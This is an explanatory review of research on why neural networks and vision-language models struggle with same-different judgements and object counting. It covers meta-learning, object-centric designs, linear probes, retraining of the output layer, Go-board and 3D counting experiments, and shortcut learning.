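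Neither pretraining nor architecture is sufficient alone. The transformer had little success from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make it transfer broadly either, since it scored only 58% to 66% on the other three kinds after tuning on squiggles. A CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 averaged 83.9% in the same test, so the transformer seems to have an advantage. This might be because attention can compare any two patches directly, without a separate template for each displacement. It is less clear why CLIP helps so much, because it differs from ImageNet training in the number and variety of images as well as in its captions, some of which may contain phrases such as "two of".

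The success also depends partly on luck. One of the five tuning runs on squiggles transferred much worse than the others, although all five started from the same pretrained weights.

### How similar is the same?

Some of the remaining errors come from a misplaced cut-off between "same" and "different". On squiggles, the transformer tuned on photographs had an accuracy of 50.0% but an AUC of 0.63, and the CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 50.1% but an AUC of 0.83. The ResNet's scores separated "same" from "different" pairs fairly well, but the cut-off it had learned from photographs was wrong for squiggles.

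The transformer tuned on squiggles did almost perfectly on most of Puebla and Bowers's new image sets but failed on lines and made many errors on arrows. In the lines set, the two shapes in each "different" pair are mirror images, and the transformer judged every such pair to be the same. Tartaglini and colleagues then made mirror-image pairs from their own objects and labelled them "different". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs. Networks may learn to ignore reflections, which helps them recognise objects such as cats, because they often see horizontally flipped copies of images during pretraining.

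The transformer also output "same" for nearly all pairs of rectangles or straight lines that differed only in size. It seems to treat two objects as the same if they are similar enough, and these pairs are more alike than any two squiggles.

A loose standard of sameness helps on other tests. On realistic images of three-dimensional objects, where two copies of an object could face different ways and never matched pixel for pixel, the CLIP-pretrained transformers scored 80% to 90% without further training. So not every error on Puebla and Bowers's sets should count as a failure to compare objects. The size errors are harder to excuse, because only exact copies were labeled the same in training.

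### Learning from one set of examples to judge another

Small convolutional networks can learn the same-different relation without pretraining if the training procedure changes. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two, four or six convolutional layers on SVRT problem 1 and Puebla and Bowers's nine variants. With ordinary training on all ten kinds of shape, accuracy on new images of those kinds was almost exactly at chance, with a few exceptions. For example, a two-layer network scored 99% on a set in which each "different" pair is a polygon and a scrambled copy of it.

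They then used the same data for meta-learning, which looks for weights that a small amount of further training can adapt to each kind of shape. Let θ be the shared weights and Lₜ the loss on shapes of kind t. Ordinary training minimises the sum of Lₜ(θ) over all kinds, while meta-learning minimises

Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)).

The term inside the brackets is the result of one gradient step of size α. In each episode, the network takes this step on 4 to 10 labelled images, the support set. The outer loss then measures its accuracy on three other images of the same kind, and training adjusts θ to reduce that loss. Details of particular shapes in the support set are unlikely to help with the other three images, so Gupta and colleagues argue that this training favours more abstract features.

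The two-layer network still did no better than chance on most kinds of shape, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten. When one kind was left out of training and used as the test, accuracy was about 95% or higher except on arrows, lines and the scrambled polygons. Lines were the hardest, but accuracy on them was consistently above chance.

This result is strong evidence that the earlier failures on these shapes were not due to a lack of expressivity, because the six-layer design can perform the task. It is weaker evidence that the network learned one rule for all shapes. A test episode normally starts with a support set, so the network, unlike Puebla and Bowers's networks, would have received a few labelled examples of the new kind of shape. A gradient step on those examples might only move a misplaced cut-off between "same" and "different". Testing the meta-learned network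 without this step would help show how much of the improvement comes from a better comparison.

### Building the comparison into the network

Another approach is to separate the objects before comparing them. Ricci and colleagues found that a network learns PSVRT easily, even in large images, when it receives each object in its own channel. The objects are then always in known places, so the network needs only one set of comparisons.

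Puebla and Bowers tested whether separating the objects also leads to transfer. They passed each object through its own copy of a ResNet, with shared weights, and combined the results. Networks trained on only one kind of shape still did poorly on lines and scrambled polygons. Broader training raised performance on one difficult new set from poor to excellent, but transfer remained incomplete.

*The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (Puebla and Bowers, 2023) tested six models, most with special mechanisms for finding or remembering objects. Several did better than ResNet-50 on the sets where ResNet-50 did worst, but none did well on all 14. One model with an external memory stayed at chance on every set, including the kind it had trained on. Further analysis showed that it could learn the task only when each object was centred in a separate image.

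A more recent design builds the comparison into the network's structure. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, use a pretrained module to find the objects and convert each into a string of bits. Lookup tables then compare the corresponding bits of two objects. Each table has only four entries, one for each combination of two bits, so it can easily learn to signal whether they match. Every pair of objects uses the same tables.

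In the hardest test, the model trained on only 5 of 100 objects and then had to judge the other 95. Five objects give 5 identical pairs and 10 different ones, so a flexible network can easily memorise them all. ResNet-50 scored 66.6%, the best earlier model 88.0%, and the new model 98.6%, with less than a twentieth as many weights as ResNet-50. This shows how much a suitable architecture can reduce the training data needed, but the designers built in the idea of comparing corresponding features. The test also varies the objects more than the style of image, so it does not show whether the model would handle Puebla and Bowers's sets.

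The same paper includes a task in which the model is shown one pair of objects and must choose another pair with the same relation. If the first two objects differ, for instance, the right answer is a pair whose objects also differ. ResNet-50 scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the new model scored 88.5%.

General vision-language models also get better at matching relations instead of appearances as they get larger. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) shows them two samples that share only the number of objects, such as three red squares and three blue triangles. The models must then choose which matches the samples, three green circles or five red squares. In three families of open models, the share of answers that matched the number rose by 30 to 73 percentage points with model size.

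## Do these failures appear in realistic vision models?

Most of the networks in these experiments were small and started from random weights. A modern vision-language model has billions of weights and has already trained on a huge collection of images and text before it is tested. Usually, a vision encoder cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. A language model then processes these tokens together with the question and writes the answer.

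When such a model gives a wrong answer, either the encoder has lost the necessary information or the language model has failed to use it. Researchers distinguish these cases with a probe, a small and often linear model trained to predict a property from the network's internal values. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If a probe can predict the number of objects from the visual tokens, the encoder has kept that information.

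### How quickly the scores change

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven simple tasks with geometric drawings, such as counting how often two lines cross. The four models averaged 58.07%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%.

Newer models do much better on some tests of this kind. CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a photograph (from 2 to 10), is nearly solved. In February 2026, Wizwand's *General VQA on CountBench*, a table of published results, listed 97.35% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88.88% for GPT-5.

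Other photographs are harder, including those in a test run by Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision software. Roboflow's *GPT-6 Astra vs Muse Spark 1.2* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 80.2% for counting at low reasoning effort and 81.1% at high effort, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Its *Claude Fable 5*, with results from October 2026, reports 63.5% for that model on counting, which is the median of the 63 models tested. The median for identifying things is 84.4%, and Claude Fable 5 leads on that task. The two tasks may not be equally hard, but current models seem to be better at naming things in an image than at counting them.

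Vision models still struggle with some tasks that adults find easy. *Technical Performance*, a review by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the top model on one benchmark read analog clocks correctly 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* lists a best score of 68.5%, from Kimi K2.6, on visual puzzles based on skills that people develop in early childhood. The list includes only four models, so stronger models that aren't on it may do better.

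Scores like these don't explain why a model fails, so researchers look for the cause using artificial images in which they can change one thing at a time. These tests measure how well a model reads an image directly. A model that can write and run code could often avoid the problem, because a short image-processing program can count separate shapes on a plain background.

### Counting shapes

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, drew non-overlapping triangles, circles and squares of equal size on a white canvas. Each image contained one, two or three types of shape, with 1 to 20 of each type. Eight models had to count each type in 200 images per condition. The table shows the percentage of counts that four of the models got exactly right.

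| Model | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 54 | 30 |
| GLM 4.5V | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 23 |

The best model got only 60% right when counting with a single type, though the abstract describes such counting as reliable. Most of its errors were small, since its answers were off by 4% on average.

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop from left to right to the mixing of types. But an image with three types also has about 31 shapes on average, compared with 10 or 11 for a single type, so crowding could cause part of the drop. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* that crowding matters even without mixing. They tested open models on images with up to 50 objects. Most had an average relative error below 10% on images with fewer than ten objects, and the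 error grew steeply beyond 30.

Mixing has its own effect, however. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, placed one to nine shapes in separate cells of a 9 × 9 grid on a black background. They then added other shapes and asked models to count the large magenta circles. Small red stars lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points across seven models, and large red circles lowered it by 23. Distractors generally lowered accuracy more when they looked more like the target. One model, InternVL3, did slightly better with most kinds of distractor, perhaps because it had trained on more crowded scenes.

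Asking the question differently did not help much. When Guo and colleagues told the models to count the left half of the image, then the right half, and add the results, Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 60% to 47%. When told to count one type of object at a time, it scored 35%. Comparing that score with the 60% may not be fair, because the 60% is for images with a single type of object, and counting type by type makes sense only when there are several. Sengupta and colleagues found that describing the target's pattern, colour and shape in the question lowered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on textured objects from 24% to 13%.

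### Retraining only the output layer

Alghisi and colleagues also looked for the point inside the models where counting goes wrong. The final layer of a language model turns its last internal vector h into a score for every possible next token. The score for the digit 7, for instance, is a weighted sum

w₇ · h

where w₇ is the list of weights for that digit. A linear probe has the same form, with one list of weights per answer. When they trained such a probe on the vector h of LLaVA-OneVision, it gave the right count almost every time. The model's own output layer, which receives the same vector, was right about 30 percentage points less often. Other models showed a similar gap.

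If the probe's result holds up, some setting of the output layer's weights would give the right answers, so the layer is expressive enough. Alghisi and colleagues therefore retrained only this layer of each model. The training images contained white shapes and coloured plus signs, none of which appeared in the test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3 | 73.5 |
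| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7 | 66.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5 | 81.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | 80.1 |

The average gain was 17 points, and the largest was 21. This is strong evidence that the models contained information about the count that their outputs did not reflect. However, retraining the output layer on real photographs raised accuracy on other real photographs by only 4.5 points on average, to 62.2%. Real scenes add difficulties, such as partly hidden objects, that may affect earlier layers.

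The near-perfect probe and the 78% average after retraining may differ because the probe was trained and tested on the same 24 kinds of object, whereas the retrained layer had to handle new ones. Weights that work for one kind of object may not fully work for another. The test images could also have inflated the probe's accuracy, because they use 729 arrangements of positions and each arrangement occurs with all 24 objects. Unless the cross-validation kept all copies of an arrangement in the same fold, the probe could have recognised some arrangements from its training data without counting anything.

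### Stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model from scratch so they could control exactly what it learned. Its encoder and language model each had two layers. The model had to count the black stones in images of a 19 × 19 Go board. The number of white stones also varied, so the model could not work out the answer from the total area covered by stones alone.

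The language model first learned to count up to 99 target characters in strings of text. The whole model then trained on boards with up to 49 black stones while continuing to train on text. It could therefore write the numbers from 50 to 99, but had never produced them in answer to an image.

After training, the model counted perfectly up to 99 in text and up to 49 stones on boards. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy fell to zero. Text counting failed in the same way at 100, so the model had not learned a general rule for counting in either case. Its wrong answers on large boards were mostly 49, small numbers such as 5 or 6, or blank.

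To check whether the encoder still registered the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe f to recognise a black stone from the visual token zᵢ of a single position. Adding up its answers over the board gives

N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁).

The probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, but N matched the true count almost exactly up to 120. The model's answer also depended on the tokens that the probe marked as black stones. When Pang and colleagues masked between one and five of them, the answer fell by exactly that number.

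This shows that the encoder still represents the individual stones on a crowded board. It does not show that the model computes their number, because the probe only recognises individual stones and the researchers' program adds them up. Recognising the stones is also easy here, since each one fills exactly one patch.

A comparison task gives better evidence that the model has some information about the total. The model received a board and a string of text and had to classify whether they contained equal numbers of targets. It trained with at most 49 stones, but was still right more than 70% of the time with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%. Above 100, it did no better than chance. A rough estimate may be enough for many of these comparisons, so the result doesn't prove that the model has an exact count.

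Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate representations of number for images and text, with no link between them for quantities it has not seen. In support, they report that the two kinds of counting needed entirely different attention heads in 73.6% of cases. The training data may offer a simpler explanation. No number above 49 was ever the right answer to a question about an image, so the model could lower its loss by giving all such numbers low scores for image inputs. The same thing probably happened to the convolutional network that never had to light a pixel in one quadrant of its canvas.

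Pang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a large pretrained model, on 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. It counted well up to about five, was close to guessing above eight, and was almost always wrong at 15. Its accuracy fell far less on text. The probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and individual stones remained easy to detect through the first 40 of the 63 language-model layers examined.

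Qwen3-VL's failures only partly resemble the small model's. Its training images must have included many groups of six to fifteen objects, so it is not failing on quantities beyond its training range. Its errors also spread widely around the true number, as rough estimates would, rather than collecting at a particular boundary.

### Counting in three dimensions

An October 2026 benchmark contains thirteen tasks about 3D shapes, most of them built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and shown from two opposite sides. Thirty volunteers averaged 70.0%. The best of sixteen models, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 51.5%, and always giving the most common answer to each task would score 36.7%. The best models did better than people at judging whether an object fits into a container, but far worse at counting the blocks of each colour. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the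 best model.

Requiring every count to be right is strict, since a model that independently counted each of eight colours correctly 90% of the time would get all eight right only 43% of the time. But the twelve open models also did poorly on individual counts, averaging 32.5% accuracy for colours present in the object. Asking about one colour at a time raised this only to 33.2%.

Further experiments on Qwen3.5-27B help to locate the cause. The percentages are for complete answers with every colour right.

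| Condition | Complete answers right |
|---|---|
| Original 3D images | 3.0% |
| Same blocks shown as separate flat tiles | 52.4% |
| Probe on the tokens entering the language model | 65.0% |
| 3D images, after training the language model on 800 examples | 68.6% |

Much of the information about the colours therefore reaches the language model. Training improved the answers greatly even though the vision encoder stayed frozen, so the encoder was not the main obstacle. The probe learned from 800 objects and used attention to select the relevant tokens, so its success shows only that a small trained network can recover the counts. The original model may not have computed them.

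The new skill did not carry over well to a closely related question. When asked which colours were most common, the model was right 35.0% of the time from the images, but 74.2% of the time when it was given its own colour counts as text. Where those counts were all correct, it answered 99.4% of the questions correctly from the text and 40.8% of the same questions from the images. The model could find the most common colour from a list of counts, but it did not produce that list itself when answering from an image.

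With longer reasoning, accuracy rose on counting the distinct colours but fell from 37.4% to 19.8% on estimating the total number of blocks. In 42 of 44 written solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the model misread the image, and it often carried the error through to the end.

### Filled squares and text symbols

In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) gave Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking images of 15 × 15 grids to copy. In one version, full stops marked the empty cells and hash signs marked the filled ones. In the other, the filled cells were black squares, with no grid lines. The models copied the text symbols fairly well but were much worse at locating the squares.

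With text symbols, Claude and ChatGPT got about 91% of the cells right. This figure overstates their performance, because the sparsest grid has only 24 filled cells out of 225, so an answer with every cell empty would get 89% of that grid right. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of cells reported as filled that are actually filled with the share of filled cells that the model finds. It was about 84% for these two models and 63% for Gemini.

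Both versions have the same pattern of filled cells, so a general inability to represent position does not explain the difference. The difference may arise because the models trained on far more images of text than of unlabelled squares. It may instead arise because a row of symbols has a natural reading order and visible gaps, whereas a row of empty cells without grid lines has nothing for the model to count. Testing plain squares with grid lines would help distinguish these explanations.

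### Which cause fits the evidence?

The theorems on parity describe targets for which the gradient contains almost no information, and counting is not one of them. If all counts from 0 to 49 are equally common on a 19 × 19 board, the presence of a black stone at one position has a correlation of about 0.16 with the total, whereas a single bit of a long parity is uncorrelated with the answer. A network that recognises most of the stones also gets close to the right number, so each additional stone it recognises reduces its error. The small Go model did learn to count perfectly within its training range.

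None of these experiments measures the condition number of the loss, so poor conditioning could still slow the training of large models. It is unlikely to be the main obstacle in the 3D task, since 800 examples were enough for a large improvement.

Architecture has some influence on how well models count. Alghisi and colleagues found that five of seven models counted more accurately when the objects were close together, and only CLIP and PaliGemma 2 did better when they were scattered. The researchers had expected the models to undercount objects placed close together, because several could fall into one patch. Sengupta and colleagues tested whether models spread their attention too thinly by increasing the attention weights on visual tokens, but this improved counting only modestly.

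| Failure | Best-supported cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up to nine plain shapes | Information present but unused | Retraining only the output layer adds 17 points on average |
| Small Go model above 49 stones | Lack of training data | Accuracy collapses at the first count missing from the training images |
| Qwen3-VL above about five stones | Information present but unused | A probe detects each stone, but the model doesn't combine them correctly |
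| Counting coloured blocks in 3D | Unused information and lack of training data | 800 examples help greatly with the encoder frozen |
| Locating plain squares | Unclear | Text symbols in the same positions are easier |

Unused information and a lack of training data are related causes, because a model learns to use information only if doing so lowers its training loss. Captions rarely require an exact count of twelve similar objects, so a language model can learn to describe images very well without learning to add up its visual tokens. Pang and colleagues argue that more data alone will not solve the problem and that models need a built-in link between visual and verbal numbers. But their experiments did not vary the amount of data, and the gains from a few hundred examples in the 3D task suggest that the right kind of data can help a lot.

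### Do natural images avoid the hard cases?

Deep learning works well on photographs despite the theorems, and a common explanation is that natural labels correlate with simple features. For example, green and brown textures make the label "forest" more likely, and a wheel makes "car" more likely. Abbe and Sandon similarly suggest that even a random network computes something slightly correlated with a typical image label.

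The correlation need not be strong. A feature with a correlation of c stands out from random fluctuation after about 1/c² examples, so a correlation of 0.01 takes about 10,000, and large image collections have millions. By contrast, no realistic amount of data is enough to find such a feature in a random parity of 30 bits.

This argument explains why image classifiers learn at all. It also fits the finding that adding coordinate channels hardly affected a ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where texture and shape predict the label much better than exact position does. But the advantage depends on the labels as much as on the images. If someone labelled photographs of trees by whether the number of leaves was odd, no simple feature would predict the label, even though the images would be as natural as before. In the smaller case of random-bit squares, networks easily learned one set of labels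 for the squares and often failed on another.

Models can also fail through shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the rule people want the model to learn. Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions first, makes this more likely when the feature is simple. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues observed a version of this bias when networks preferred the function that multiplies together the fewest bits.

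Large models behave as if they used shortcuts when a familiar object has an unusual number of parts. Five leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, all reported 13 stripes on a flag that had 14 instead of the usual 13, and 32 pieces on a chessboard that had 31. Sengupta and colleagues attribute such errors to models relying on memorised patterns. In ordinary photographs, recognising the flag is a faster and more reliable way to get the answer than counting its stripes, so training does little to encourage counting.

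A short calculation shows how much a shortcut weakens the signal for the true rule. Let y be a label of ±1 that the true rule always predicts, and let s be a shortcut, also ±1, whose correlation with y is c. With the squared loss, the best prediction from the shortcut alone is c·s. Once the network has learned this, the remaining error is y − c·s, and its average product with the output of the true rule is

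E[(y − c·s) y] = 1 − c².

Without the shortcut, it would be 1. If the shortcut is right for 95% of the training examples, c is 0.9 and 19% of the signal remains. If it is right for 99%, only 4% remains, and if it is always right, none remains and training gives the model no reason to learn the true rule. The random fluctuations shrink too, because most errors are now small, so the batch needed to detect the signal grows by a factor of only about 1/(1 − c²), which is about 5 at 95% and 25 at 99%. An imperfect shortcut therefore slows learning of the true rule.

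Simple features sometimes help a network learn a complex rule. In a staircase target such as x₁ + x₁x₂, learning the first term helps the network learn the second. Whether a rule's correlation with simple features helps a model learn it depends on whether those features are building blocks of the rule or substitutes for it. Edges and textures are probably building blocks for recognising objects, which would explain why image classification works so well. Recognising a flag does not help a model count its stripes in the same way, because the model can give the typical number for that flag instead of counting.

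Tests can also contain shortcuts, so a high score is evidence of visual ability only if it falls when the images are removed. When researchers removed the images from the 3D benchmark, three models gave the same answer to every question in some tasks and still scored 51% on one and 43% on another. In a multiple-choice version of the block-counting task, where the correct answer was always the third of five options, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without any image.

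### What small experiments can predict

The theorem on gradient variance holds for any fixed weights, so it applies to pretrained models too. For example, a dataset might contain photographs of 30 coins in fixed positions, with each coin equally likely to show heads or tails. After pretraining, someone chooses a random subset of the positions and labels each photograph by whether the number of heads in that subset is even. If the model learns only by gradient descent on these labels, its average gradient is almost the same for every subset, however good its vision encoder is.

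Pretraining would help with a different version of the task, in which all 30 coins matter. The model could already be able to count heads and tell odd numbers from even ones, so it would only have to learn that this is the rule. If it can run code, it could also solve the version with a hidden subset without gradient descent, by writing down the coins in about 40 photographs and using Gaussian elimination. It would have to read the coins very accurately, though, because elimination tolerates few errors, and misreading just 1% of the coins would put an error in about a quarter of the photographs.

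Failures that depend on the starting weights are poor evidence about large models, because pretraining replaces those weights. For example, a vision transformer could not tell whether two squiggles were the same until it was pretrained. Failures of minimal networks on XOR or the Game of Life are also poor evidence, because models with billions of weights have many more units than these small rules require.

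A cause that is enough to make a small model fail may not be the reason a large model fails. The small Go model counted correctly only up to the largest count in its training images. If Qwen3-VL's errors had the same cause, its accuracy should stay high up to the largest counts that are common in its training images. Instead, it drops steeply above about five stones, even though everyday photographs often contain more than five objects and the information about each stone is still there.
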